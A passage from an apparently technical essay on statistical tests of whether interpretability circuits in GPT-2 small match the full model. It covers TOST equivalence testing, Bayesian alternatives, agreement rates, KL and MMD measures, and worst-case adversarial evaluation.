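The Tracr circuits also pass, with p-values of 1.000, but this is weak support for the test. A compiled model that runs its program without error gets the same score on every input, and a constant score is statistically independent of every other variable. Any subgraph of such a model would therefore pass, even if it was not the true circuit.

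Even a convincing pass would not quite establish that removing the circuit eliminates the model's ability to do the task, which is the ideal Shi and colleagues state. If the remaining network favored the right name by three logits on every IOI prompt, it would still have the ability, but its constant score would be independent of the full model's. A remaining network that had lost the ability could also fail the test if its poor scores happened to rise and fall with the full model's, perhaps because some names are easier than others for both.

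The third strict test, for unnecessary edges, also takes success as its null hypothesis, in this case that the edge matters. It compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing irrelevant edges that the researchers added at random. Lack of data is less of a worry here, since Shi and colleagues drew between 1,000 and 10,000 random edges for each circuit. But they also divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges they test to limit false alarms, which favors the circuit by making it harder to reject the hypothesis that an edge matters. The results for Docstring are also inconsistent, since it passes in the main table but fails in the appendix.

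### Are the tests stringent?

Shi and colleagues call three of their tests stringent, and write that passing one is strong evidence that a circuit comes close to the ideal. Their results give this some support, since no natural circuit passed the equivalence test and only Induction passed the independence test. With many prompts, the equivalence test is too strict in one respect, because it fails a circuit that falls short by a tiny amount on every prompt.

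When a test's null hypothesis is a match, its stringency depends on the number of prompts. With the same formula and the same ε, the IOI circuit fails 96% of the time with 100 prompts and 26% of the time with 20. A pass is strong evidence of a match only if the test has high power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the desired result for these two tests is to retain the null hypothesis, and that they did not study the Type II error. In the equivalence test, a Type II error means passing a circuit as equivalent when its share of wins is outside the tolerated range.

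The omission does little harm to the paper's main conclusion, that natural circuits fall short of the ideal, because that conclusion rests mostly on rejections. Shi and colleagues are also careful to draw a formal conclusion, "non-equivalence" or "non-independence", only from a rejection. The omission matters more for their judgement that the Induction circuit is the closest to the ideal, which rests partly on that circuit's pass on independence. It also matters if someone later uses the software to show that a new circuit matches its model, because they could pass by running only 20 prompts. Reversing the null hypothesis with the same tolerance would prevent this, because even a circuit that truly wins half the time would then need roughly 200 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

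### Tests that a circuit has to earn

The same paper contains tests that reverse the burden of proof. One is the comparison with random subgraphs from the first section, which Shi and colleagues call the *sufficiency* test. The null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being closer to the model than a random subgraph is, and the circuit passes only if the data reject this. Closeness here depends on the squared difference between the scores, so large mismatches count for more than small ones, unlike in the equivalence test.

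For each comparison, they draw 100 random subgraphs, building each one by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until they have collected enough edges. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them, because a threshold of 95 would pass a circuit that truly beats only 90% of random subgraphs about 6% of the time. With 28 random subgraphs or fewer, a circuit could not pass even if it beat every one. In the equivalence test, by contrast, no circuit can fail with six prompts or fewer.

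All four natural circuits do well in these comparisons. The Docstring and Induction circuits are significantly closer to their models than random subgraphs with 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random subgraphs with 90% of the edges, despite being far smaller. Too little data would have prevented these passes, so they are evidence in a way that a pass on the equivalence test would not be. However, the calculation draws 100 random subgraphs but treats the prompts as fixed, so it does not account for the chance that a new set of prompts would change the ranking.

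A companion test, *partial necessity*, checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random subgraph of the same size. All four circuits pass when the random subgraphs come from the rest of the network, but Docstring fails when they come from the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, at least when they took the replacement values from altered prompts. They conclude that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

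Later work has also put the burden of proof on the researcher making the claim. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which studies small sets of attention heads, uses the null hypothesis that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. It repeats the whole procedure for selecting heads under this hypothesis and counts a result only if it would be unusual if the hypothesis were true. As the paper notes, rejecting the hypothesis does not show that the selected heads are the smallest possible set or the only one.

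Passing the sufficiency test also doesn't show how close a circuit is to the full model. The IOI circuit passes, but in measurements by Conmy and colleagues it outscores GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts, and its average score is 0.87 logits lower. To support a claim of equivalence, a test would need both the sufficiency test's burden of proof and a limit on the size of d.

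## Two one-sided tests, step by step

The FDA recommended the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) for generic drugs. When TOST is applied to a circuit, the null hypothesis is that the circuit differs from the full model by at least δ, and the tests account for the size of d.

### The two null hypotheses

A circuit can miss the margin by scoring too low or too high. TOST therefore splits the null hypothesis of the equivalence test in two. If μ is the true average of d over all prompts, they are:

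- *Lower null*: μ ≤ −δ (the circuit falls short of the model by at least the margin).
- *Upper null*: μ ≥ +δ (the circuit exceeds the model by at least the margin).

Rejecting the lower null supports the conclusion that μ is above −δ, and rejecting the upper null supports the conclusion that μ is below +δ. A researcher who rejects both can conclude that μ lies between −δ and +δ.

Each null has its own t statistic. Write d̄ for the average of d in the sample, s for its standard deviation and n for the number of prompts, so that the standard error (SE) is s/√n. Then

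t for the lower null = (d̄ + δ) / SE

t for the upper null = (δ − d̄) / SE

Each statistic is the distance from the sample average to one edge of the margin, measured in standard errors. It is positive if the average is on the inner side of that edge, and a large value is evidence against the null.

The lower null covers every shortfall of δ or more, and the probability of a t at least as large as the one observed depends on the value of μ. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, uses the highest of these probabilities as the p-value, which always occurs at the edge of the null, μ = −δ. If the values of d are independent and normally distributed, t follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom when μ = −δ. This bell curve has slightly heavier tails than the normal curve because s is only an estimate. The upper null works the same way at μ = +δ.

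The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two, since the claim needs both rejections. For the imaginary circuit with eight prompts, d̄ is −0.40 and the standard error is 0.21. With δ = 0.5:

- lower null: t = 0.10/0.21 = 0.48, p = 0.32
- upper null: t = 0.90/0.21 = 4.28, p = 0.002

The result is 0.32, so the data do not support equivalence. They rule out a circuit that scores half a logit too high, but not one that scores half a logit too low.

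Software often prints all three p-values, and readers can easily pick the wrong one. In an example from marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a statistical model predicts that a car will travel 19.7 miles per gallon, and the analyst tests whether the true value lies between 17 and 18. The p-value is 0.004 for the test against values below 17 and 0.951 for the test against values above 18. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two, 0.951.

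A failed TOST does not show that the circuit and the model differ by δ or more. Schuirmann explains that when drug products fail the test, equivalence has not been shown, but another study of the same products could still establish it.

### The 90% interval

The same decision can be read off a confidence interval. Let t* be the value that a t statistic must reach for a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which is 1.895 for eight prompts and 1.660 for 100. Rearranging the two conditions gives

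(d̄ + δ) / SE ≥ t*, which is the same as d̄ − t*·SE ≥ −δ

(δ − d̄) / SE ≥ t*, which is the same as d̄ + t*·SE ≤ +δ

The quantities d̄ − t*·SE and d̄ + t*·SE are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, because t* leaves 5% in each tail. A circuit therefore passes TOST at the 0.05 threshold exactly when its 90% interval lies inside the margin. For a general threshold α, the interval has confidence level 1 − 2α. The SAS statistical software manual page *TOST Equivalence Test* explains that this is why the program prints this interval next to the usual one.

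For the imaginary circuit, the 90% interval used to test equivalence runs from −0.80 to just below zero, so the smallest margin the circuit could have passed is 0.80 logits. A two-sided difference test at the 0.05 threshold uses the 95% interval, which runs from −0.90 to +0.10 and includes zero. A reader who used the 90% interval for the difference test would wrongly report a significant difference.

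A test with a 5% error rate goes with a 90% interval, but it can also be matched to a 95% confidence set. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe how to construct such sets. One way is to extend the 90% interval, where necessary, until it includes zero. If μ is negative, the extended interval can miss it only by starting too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same limit applies to ending too low when μ is positive. Extending the interval to zero never changes whether it fits inside the margin, so the test result stays the same.

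### Why two tests need no correction

TOST can run both of its tests at the 5% level, although researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Hemerik explains that at most one of the two nulls can be true, since μ cannot be below −δ and above +δ at once. If μ is exactly −δ, a researcher can declare equivalence by mistake only by rejecting the lower null, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the upper null as well cannot make the mistake more likely.

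The principle is more general than TOST. Berger and Hsu call a test an *intersection-union test* if it succeeds only when every component test rejects. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts this with the union-intersection method, in which a single rejection is enough, so each individual test has to use a stricter level than the overall error rate.

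To claim that a method found equivalent circuits for both IOI and Greater-Than, a researcher can run TOST on each task at the 0.05 threshold without correcting for multiple tests, because the claim requires both tests to pass. A researcher who tests ten circuits and reports whichever ones pass does need a correction. If all ten had a true gap exactly at the margin and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false equivalence could be as high as 40%.

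### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 logits, which is 12.9% of GPT-2 small's average score of 3.56. That leaves 87.1%, so the published figures of 13% and 87% are correct. In the notation used here, d̄ is −0.46.

TOST also needs a sample size and a standard deviation for d, assumed here to be 100 prompts and 1.0. The standard error is then 0.10 and the 90% interval is −0.46 ± 0.166, so the circuit's shortfall is between 0.29 and 0.63 logits. The table shows the test results for margins of 10% and 20% of the model's score, without yet considering whether either margin is right.

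| Margin | Lower null | Upper null | p-value for equivalence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (0.356 logits) | t = −1.04, p = 0.85 | t = 8.16, p < 0.001 | 0.85 | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 20% (0.712 logits) | t = 2.52, p = 0.007 | t = 11.72, p < 0.001 | 0.007 | Equivalent |

The difference test has no margin, so its result is the same in both rows. The average is 4.6 standard errors below zero, and p is below 0.001. The circuit differs from the model, but it can still count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Here the margin must exceed 0.63 logits, or about 18% of the model's score.

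The standard deviation is an assumption, but the circuit would pass the test at the 20% margin with any value up to about 1.5 logits. It would fail at the 10% margin with any value, because the sample average is outside that margin. The calculation also assumes that the 100 prompts are independent, and prompts built from the same few templates may not be.

The published gap matters more. Shi and colleagues write that Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 0.2 for this circuit. That matches neither the 0.46 logits nor the 13%, and may come from a different version of the paper. Conmy and colleagues, who measured the circuit under a different set-up, found a gap of 0.87 logits and a model score of 4.11. With the same assumed sample size and spread, the three figures give these results:

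| Gap in logits | 90% interval for d | 10% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (as Shi and colleagues quote it) | −0.37 to −0.03 | Fails (p = 0.06) | Passes |
| 0.46 (Wang and colleagues) | −0.63 to −0.29 | Fails | Passes |
| 0.87 (Conmy and colleagues) | −1.04 to −0.70 | Fails | Fails |

The 0.20 row narrowly fails, and about 115 prompts with the same average and spread would have been enough to pass. More prompts would not make the other two rows pass at the 10% margin unless the average gap shrank. An equivalence claim for "the IOI circuit" therefore has to specify the prompts and the ablation as well as the margin.

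If the margin is a percentage of the model's average, and that average comes from the same 100 prompts as d, the margin varies from sample to sample. Wang and colleagues measured the model's average on 100,000 prompts, so a researcher can safely treat 10% of it as a fixed number. Otherwise, the researcher can avoid the problem by testing the percentages directly. For a 10% margin, one test checks whether the average of (circuit − 0.9 × model) is above zero, and another checks whether the average of (circuit − 1.1 × model) is below zero.

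### Running a difference test as well

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test, as happened with the IOI circuit at the 20% margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend considering both tests together to distinguish a negligible difference from an unresolved one. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

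| Difference test | Equivalence test | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Passes | Any gap is smaller than δ, and its direction is unclear | An invented circuit with d̄ = −0.05 on 100 prompts, same spread, δ = 0.356 |
| Significant | Passes | There is a gap, but it is smaller than δ | IOI, δ = 0.712 |
| Significant | Does not pass | There is a gap, and it may be larger than δ | IOI, δ = 0.356 |
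| Not significant | Does not pass | The data are inconclusive | The imaginary circuit on eight prompts, δ = 0.5 |

The result in the third row is inconclusive. At the 10% margin, the IOI circuit's interval includes shortfalls of 0.30 logits, which are inside the margin, and 0.60, which are outside it. Showing that the gap is *larger* than 10% would require the whole interval to lie beyond −0.356, which would take roughly 250 prompts with the same average and spread.

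Sorting results into four outcomes is a simplification. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* distinguishes ten outcomes by where the two ends of the interval fall relative to the lower margin, zero and the upper margin, and only three of them count as equivalence.

### Both tests on pruned vision models

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, applied both tests to a problem similar to the circuit question. They removed layers from four transformers that classify images and checked whether the models kept their accuracy. Each removed layer passes its input on unchanged, which amounts to zero ablation. They removed 4, 8 or 12 units at a time: attention layers, MLPs, whole blocks (an attention layer plus an MLP) or a mixture. They then trained a new final classification layer for every version, including the unpruned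 model.

Their sample was 12 image datasets, each supplying one pair of accuracies. Because there were so few pairs and some were extreme, they replaced the t tests with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the differences. They set the margin at ±2 percentage points of accuracy before the analysis. They also report a 90% interval for the median difference, so readers can apply their own margin.

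The table shows one example of each kind of result. A positive difference means that the pruned model is more accurate.

| Model and what was removed | 90% interval (points) | p-value of difference test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 4 attention layers | −0.16 to +0.82 | 0.603 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| SwinV2, 4 MLPs | +0.34 to +1.85 | 0.010 | Equivalent, but different |
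| SwinV2, 4 blocks | +0.44 to +2.62 | 0.038 | Better, not equivalent |
| ViT, 12 blocks | −75.80 to −55.12 | 0.001 | Worse |
| DINOv2, 12 blocks | −3.58 to +1.43 | 1.000 | Inconclusive |

Twelve of the 48 combinations of model, method and number of layers removed passed the equivalence test, although four of those duplicate others because two methods chose the same layers. DINOv3, the fourth model, was significantly worse in every version.

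In the last row, the interval includes a loss of 3.5 points even though the p-value is 1.000, so a difference test alone would have missed this possible loss. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that a non-significant result is not enough to approve a pruned model for use. In DINOv2, removing blocks gave a p-value of 1.000 at all three levels of pruning, but the result was equivalent only for 4 and 8 blocks.

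The outcomes also depend on small differences in precision. SwinV2 without four blocks has a smaller estimated gain than SwinV2 without four MLPs (0.83 points against 0.93), but its wider interval puts it in a different category. One DINOv2 version passed with an interval whose upper end is 2.00. Viespoli and Nanni corrected the difference tests for multiple comparisons but used an uncorrected 0.05 threshold for each equivalence test, so anyone who picks a single winner from the list runs a higher risk of falsely claiming equivalence.

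The study is a better example of how to test a circuit for equivalence than of what evidence to collect. Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make mistakes on different images, and retraining the final layer may hide changes in what the earlier layers compute. A researcher testing a circuit would compare outputs prompt by prompt, without retraining anything.

### Circuits that outscore the model

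Viespoli and Nanni describe some pruned models as failing equivalence "in the favorable direction". Someone who wants a faster image classifier would welcome extra accuracy, so the appropriate test may be one for *non-inferiority*. This test keeps only the lower null, and a new drug, policy or pruned network passes if it is less than δ worse than the old one. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer by Lakens, presents one-sided tests of this kind as TOST with one bound moved to infinity.

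A non-inferiority test is wrong for the claim that a circuit matches its model, because a circuit that outperforms the model is also unfaithful. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute gap between the two average scores, so scoring above the model counts against a circuit as much as scoring below it by the same amount.

This is a practical concern because GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the right name. Wang and colleagues suggest that these Negative Name Mover Heads hedge the model's predictions, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Suppose that a researcher leaves such heads out and gets a circuit that scores 1.5 logits above the model on average, again with a standard error of 0.10. With δ = 0.356, the circuit passes the non-inferiority test with a t statistic of 18.6, but it fails TOST because the t statistic for the upper null is −11.4. At its average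 score, the circuit makes the right name about 158 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the model, so it greatly exaggerates the model's confidence.

TOST catches an average that is too high but misses errors that cancel out. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the Negative Name Mover Heads or the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. Its gap from the model was only 0.1 logits, presumably because it left out both helpful and unhelpful heads, whose effects roughly cancelled. With 100 prompts and the same assumed spread, it would pass the 10% margin that the full IOI circuit fails. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out the same heads in the circuit and the model and compared what was left, they found it easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete than that the full one was.

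A researcher who claims only that a circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's score should use the lower test alone. They should report that claim and not call the circuit equivalent.

### Low power in small samples

Critics are right that TOST rejects too many good circuits when data are scarce, and with little enough data it rejects all of them. A circuit can pass only if t*·SE is smaller than δ, since otherwise the 90% interval is too wide to fit inside the margin. For the eight prompts, t*·SE is 0.40 and the margin is 0.356, so the circuit could not have passed even if its average had matched the model's exactly. Schuirmann gives the equivalent limit for a drug study with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, where no observed difference is small enough to pass if the standard error is above 11.04.

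In such a study the risk of false equivalence is also zero, although up to 5% is permitted. Statisticians have therefore looked for more powerful tests whose risk is closer to 5%, and Schuirmann compares TOST with one by Hauck and Anderson. But a test that always used the full 5% would have to pass one in 20 circuits at the edge of the margin however noisy the data were, even if they gave almost no information about μ. Schuirmann argues that a sensible test should never make a given average *easier* to accept as the standard error grows, and TOST meets this requirement.

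The better remedy is usually more prompts, since they are easy to generate. When prompts are scarce, a researcher can report the interval and describe the result as inconclusive.

### Is the interval enough?

The 90% interval gives the same verdict as TOST, so one could argue that the tests are unnecessary. Tomek and colleagues agree that the two express the same decision. The interval also lets readers see which gaps remain possible and apply a stricter or looser margin. For the IOI circuit, "a shortfall of 0.29 to 0.63 logits" is far more informative than "equivalent at 20%".

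An interval supports a claim of equivalence only if the researcher chose the margin beforehand. After seeing that the interval ends at 0.63, a researcher could easily find reasons for a margin of 0.65. Treating the interval as a test makes this harder, because the researcher must state a test's null hypothesis before seeing the data. The p-value also measures how poorly the data fit a gap as large as δ. Tomek and colleagues regard it as complementary to the interval, and reporting both takes no extra work.

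### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods can give the probability that the circuit is equivalent to the model, which a p-value does not. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for μ before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The probability of equivalence is the share of the posterior between −δ and +δ, which Bayesians call the *region of practical equivalence*.

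With a flat prior, which treats all values of μ alike, the two approaches nearly coincide. The posterior probability of equivalence is then 1 minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values:

| Circuit and margin | TOST p-value | Posterior probability of equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, δ = 0.712 | 0.007 | 99% |
| IOI, δ = 0.356 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Imaginary circuit, δ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 67% |

The Bayesian answer is perhaps most useful in the last row. The TOST result there is "not shown", while the posterior probability of equivalence, given that prior, is about twice that of non-equivalence.

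Other priors can bring back the problem that TOST was meant to solve. A researcher who is confident in the imaginary circuit might choose a normal prior for μ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. The probability that μ lies within ±0.5 is then already about 95% before the circuit has run on any prompts. Updating on the eight prompts (treating their spread as known) leaves it at about 95%. If equivalence is declared at 95%, the circuit passes, although the data contributed nothing in its favor.

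Bayes factors offer some protection, because they measure how much the data change the odds. In this example the Bayes factor for equivalence is about 0.9, so the prompts count slightly against the circuit. *baymedr* presents software that calculates Bayes factors for equivalence and non-inferiority designs. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* develops another Bayesian equivalence test, but it is for two separate groups and would need adapting to paired scores. With any of these methods, readers need to see the prior and how the answer changes under a more sceptical one.

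*Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998) raises a more radical objection. It argues that establishing bioequivalence involves a decision, not only inference, so one should weight the probability of each possible gap by the harm of acting on it. Lindley finds that the result can differ seriously from that of the usual significance tests. This approach makes sense for a team deciding whether to rely on one circuit for one purpose, since the team can estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Readers of a published circuit will use it for many purposes, and the harm from a mistake will vary, so no single decision will suit them all. They can all still use an interval and a test whose rate of false equivalence is known.

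## Choosing what to compare: averages, answers, distributions and worst cases

Passing TOST supports a claim only about the average of d. Suppose a circuit scores 2 logits above the full model on half of all IOI prompts and 2 logits below it on the other half. In a sample of 100 prompts, 50 of each kind, d averages zero with a standard deviation of 2.01, and the 90% interval runs from −0.33 to +0.33. With a margin of 0.356 logits, which is 10% of GPT-2 small's average score, the circuit passes with a p-value of 0.04, even though its score differs from the model's by more than five times the margin on every prompt.

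With errors of this size, where the model makes the right name 35 times as probable as the wrong one, the circuit makes it about 260 times or about 5 times as probable. Adding prompts does not reveal the errors, because their true average is zero. With 400 prompts, the circuit passes about 95% of the time. It would usually also pass the sign test that Shi and colleagues used.

A researcher who claims equivalence has to say what is equivalent, and the right choice depends on how people will use the circuit. Matching on average may be enough for comparing two search methods, but explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires the circuit to match the model on that prompt.

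### Cancellation in the IOI circuit

Real circuits show a milder version of this problem. Miller and colleagues computed the IOI circuit's score on each prompt as a percentage of the model's, and the middle half of these percentages spanned up to 50 points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a circuit with this much variation is at least partly optimized to balance very high scores against very low ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs.

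Some of the variation is systematic. The circuit recovers more of the model's score when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second. An average over both orders hides this difference, but testing each order separately could reveal it.

Dividing by the model's score exaggerates the spread when that score is small, so Wu and colleagues also looked at the undivided gap in a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. The gap tended to be larger on prompts where the model's own preference was stronger, the opposite of the pattern for the ratio. The prompts on which the circuit appears to fail can therefore depend on which measure is used.

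### The average size of the gap

Taking the absolute value of d before averaging prevents cancellation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did this in *AtP* when estimating how much each component of a model matters, so that positive effects on some prompts would not cancel out negative effects on others. For a circuit, the null hypothesis is that the average of |d| is at least δ.

A distance cannot be negative, so there is no lower null to reject. One test is enough:

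t = (δ − average of |d|) / SE

where SE is now the standard error of the average of |d|. The imaginary circuit from the first section has an average |d| of 0.60 over its eight prompts, with a standard error of 0.13. The smallest margin it could pass is 0.84 logits, slightly more than the 0.80 it needed when the test used d. The circuit with errors of +2 and −2 has an average |d| of exactly 2, so it can't pass at any margin of 2 logits or less.

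The average of |d| is never smaller than the gap between the two average scores, so a circuit that passes this test at some δ also satisfies the weaker claim about averages at that δ. The reverse often fails because variation from prompt to prompt can raise the average of |d|. In the TOST example for IOI, the circuit had an average gap of −0.46 logits and an assumed standard deviation of 1.0. If d follows a normal distribution, the average of |d| is about 0.88 logits, or a quarter of the model's score. The circuit passed at the 20% margin on the average of d but would fail at that margin on the average of |d|, and testing more prompts would make the failure clearer.

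With resample ablation, a researcher who runs each prompt with several donors must also choose whether to average d before or after taking its absolute value. Averaging first lets errors from different donors cancel and tests the circuit's typical score on a prompt. Taking the absolute value first prevents that cancellation and tests how large the error in a single run is likely to be.

The average of |d| can be small even when the circuit misses badly on a few prompts. A circuit that matches the model exactly on 99 prompts and misses by 20 logits on the hundredth has an average |d| of 0.2. To bound how often large misses happen, a researcher has to count them.

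### Whether the answers agree

The simplest thing to count is how often the circuit and the model choose different answers. The null hypothesis is that the true rate of disagreement is at least δ. If the two disagree on k of n independent prompts, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer disagreements when the rate is exactly δ:

p = Σ C(n, j) · δ^j · (1 − δ)^(n − j), for j from 0 to k

This calculation is exact and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The δ at which p equals 0.05 is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

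| Disagreements | Upper bound with 100 prompts | Upper bound with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% |

The first row has a simple approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of seeing no disagreements in n prompts is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an r of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Finding no disagreements in 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a disagreement rate of about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a disagreement.

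Agreement is a coarse measure because the score may change a lot without changing the answer. Subtracting 2 logits from the model's score on each of the eight prompts in the TransformerLens demo would change the preferred name on only one, where the model's score is 1.72. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the same problem in a copying task that GPT-2 small gets right 99.5% of the time. An ablation may substantially reduce the model's confidence without changing any of its top answers, so the study selected heads by log probability instead.

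A high agreement rate can also come almost entirely from easy prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong, where the circuit has to make the same mistake to agree with the model. The table shows their results for two circuits that researchers found by hand.

| Circuit | Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
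|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Docstring | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | Resample | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |

In the third row, the normalised faithfulness is almost perfect, but the Docstring circuit gives the model's answer on only about 62% of all prompts. In the first row, the IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on almost 99% of prompts, because the model makes only 884 mistakes in 100,000 prompts. With enough data, the circuit would pass an equivalence test with a 2% margin despite failing to reproduce about 85% of the model's mistakes. A random sample of 100 prompts has about a 41% chance of including none that the model gets wrong.

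Circuits might agree with the model less often on its mistakes because those mistakes are close calls, which even a good circuit could easily tip the other way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes with right answers that were about equally close calls. Agreement on mistakes remained lower for every IOI circuit they tested, although several gaps shrank on other tasks.

They also got the IOI circuit to reproduce most of the model's mistakes by adding attention heads at selected positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Overall agreement rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%, so a test of the overall rate would hardly have detected the improvement.

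It makes sense to run separate equivalence tests on the prompts the full model gets wrong and the prompts it gets right. If the circuit must pass both, no correction for multiple testing is needed. Finding enough mistakes takes little compute because it only requires running the full model. Zhang and colleagues then ran the circuits on all 884 prompts the model got wrong but on only 10,000 of the others, and weighted the results to match the original mix.

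### Whole output distributions

Both the logit difference and the top answer ignore most of what a language model outputs. If a circuit prefers "Mary" to "John" by the right amount but considers "them" more likely than either, the logit difference will look perfect. To compare the probabilities of every possible next token, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ p(token) · ln [ p(token) / q(token) ]

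where p is the model's probability for a token, q is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and all other tokens 10%, while the circuit splits the probability evenly, the KL divergence is 0.37. Swapping the roles of circuit and model gives 0.51, so a paper has to state the direction.

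KL divergence gives one non-negative number per prompt, so a researcher can test its average with the same one-sided test used for |d|. Its units are harder to interpret than logits. One interpretation is that a divergence of D means the circuit's probabilities are too low by a factor of e^D, taking the geometric average over the tokens the full model would produce. A divergence of 0.1 means a factor of about 1.1, and a divergence of 5 means a factor of about 150.

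Liu and Gandy offer a more general approach, with equivalence tests for two whole distributions of any shape. One of their measures is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. Its square has three parts:

MMD² = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

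If samples A and B come from the same distribution, points in A resemble points in B as much as they resemble each other, and the estimated MMD is close to zero. The paper gives two ways to test the null hypothesis that the true MMD is at least δ.

- The *normal version* subtracts δ² from the estimated MMD², divides by a standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. It concludes equivalence if the result is far enough below zero.
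- The *bootstrap version* uses the fact that the true distance cannot exceed the observed distance plus the sampling errors of the two samples. It estimates how large those errors could be by repeatedly redrawing data from each sample. It concludes equivalence only if the observed distance plus this allowance is below δ.

In simulations, the normal version wrongly declared equivalence more often than the permitted 5%, especially when samples or margins were small. One experiment used a related distance, the kernel Stein discrepancy, which requires a formula for one of the distributions instead of a sample from it. The experiment compared 200 values drawn from a normal distribution with a second normal distribution whose mean was slightly different. When the true distance equaled a small margin, the normal version exceeded the permitted error rate, but the bootstrap version did not. The MMD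 tests showed the same pattern on images of handwritten digits.

This happens because the estimated distance follows a normal distribution only when the two distributions being compared clearly differ. As they converge, the distribution of the estimate becomes lopsided, and a test with a small margin has to work where they are close. The bootstrap version avoids the normal approximation but has less power, because the worst-case allowance is usually larger than necessary. Liu and Gandy repeated each experiment only 100 times, so a true error rate of 5% could easily show up as anything from 1% to 10%. Their simulations can therefore reveal serious failures but not small ones.

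Neither version is ready to use on circuits. The bootstrap theory for MMD assumes that the two samples are independent, but researchers normally run the circuit and the model on the same prompts. Running each on a different half of the prompts would restore independence but lose the precision that pairing provides. It might be better to resample whole prompts, keeping each pair of outputs together, but someone would need to prove that this controls the error rate and check it in simulations.

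More fundamentally, the test compares two collections of outputs without recording which prompt produced which output. Suppose the model scores 5 on half the prompts and 3 on the rest, while the circuit scores 3 on the first half and 5 on the second. The circuit is off by 2 logits on every prompt, but both collections contain equal numbers of 3s and 5s, so the MMD between them is zero. To detect this error, each data point would have to include the prompt as well as the output, and the kernel would have to measure the similarity of both. For most circuit claims, it is simpler to compute a distance on each prompt and test the average.

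### Worst cases

A circuit might have a small average KL divergence from the full model and still fail badly on a few prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in three published circuits. For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 donor prompts, ran the circuit on all one million combinations, and computed the KL divergence from the model's output for each one.

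Earlier evaluations matched each donor to its prompt. In IOI, for example, the donor and prompt mentioned the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any donor with any prompt, but also reported results for matched donors.

| Circuit | Donors | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
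| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Unmatched donors make the task harder because the parts outside the circuit carry information about a different place and object. Whether this is fair depends on the claim being tested. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it is fair because the published explanation of the IOI circuit involves only names, so the place and object should not matter. Even with matched donors, the maximum for IOI is 8.83, about 15 times the mean. The Greater-Than circuit does much better. Its top answer was the same as the model's in all ten of its worst cases with unmatched donors.

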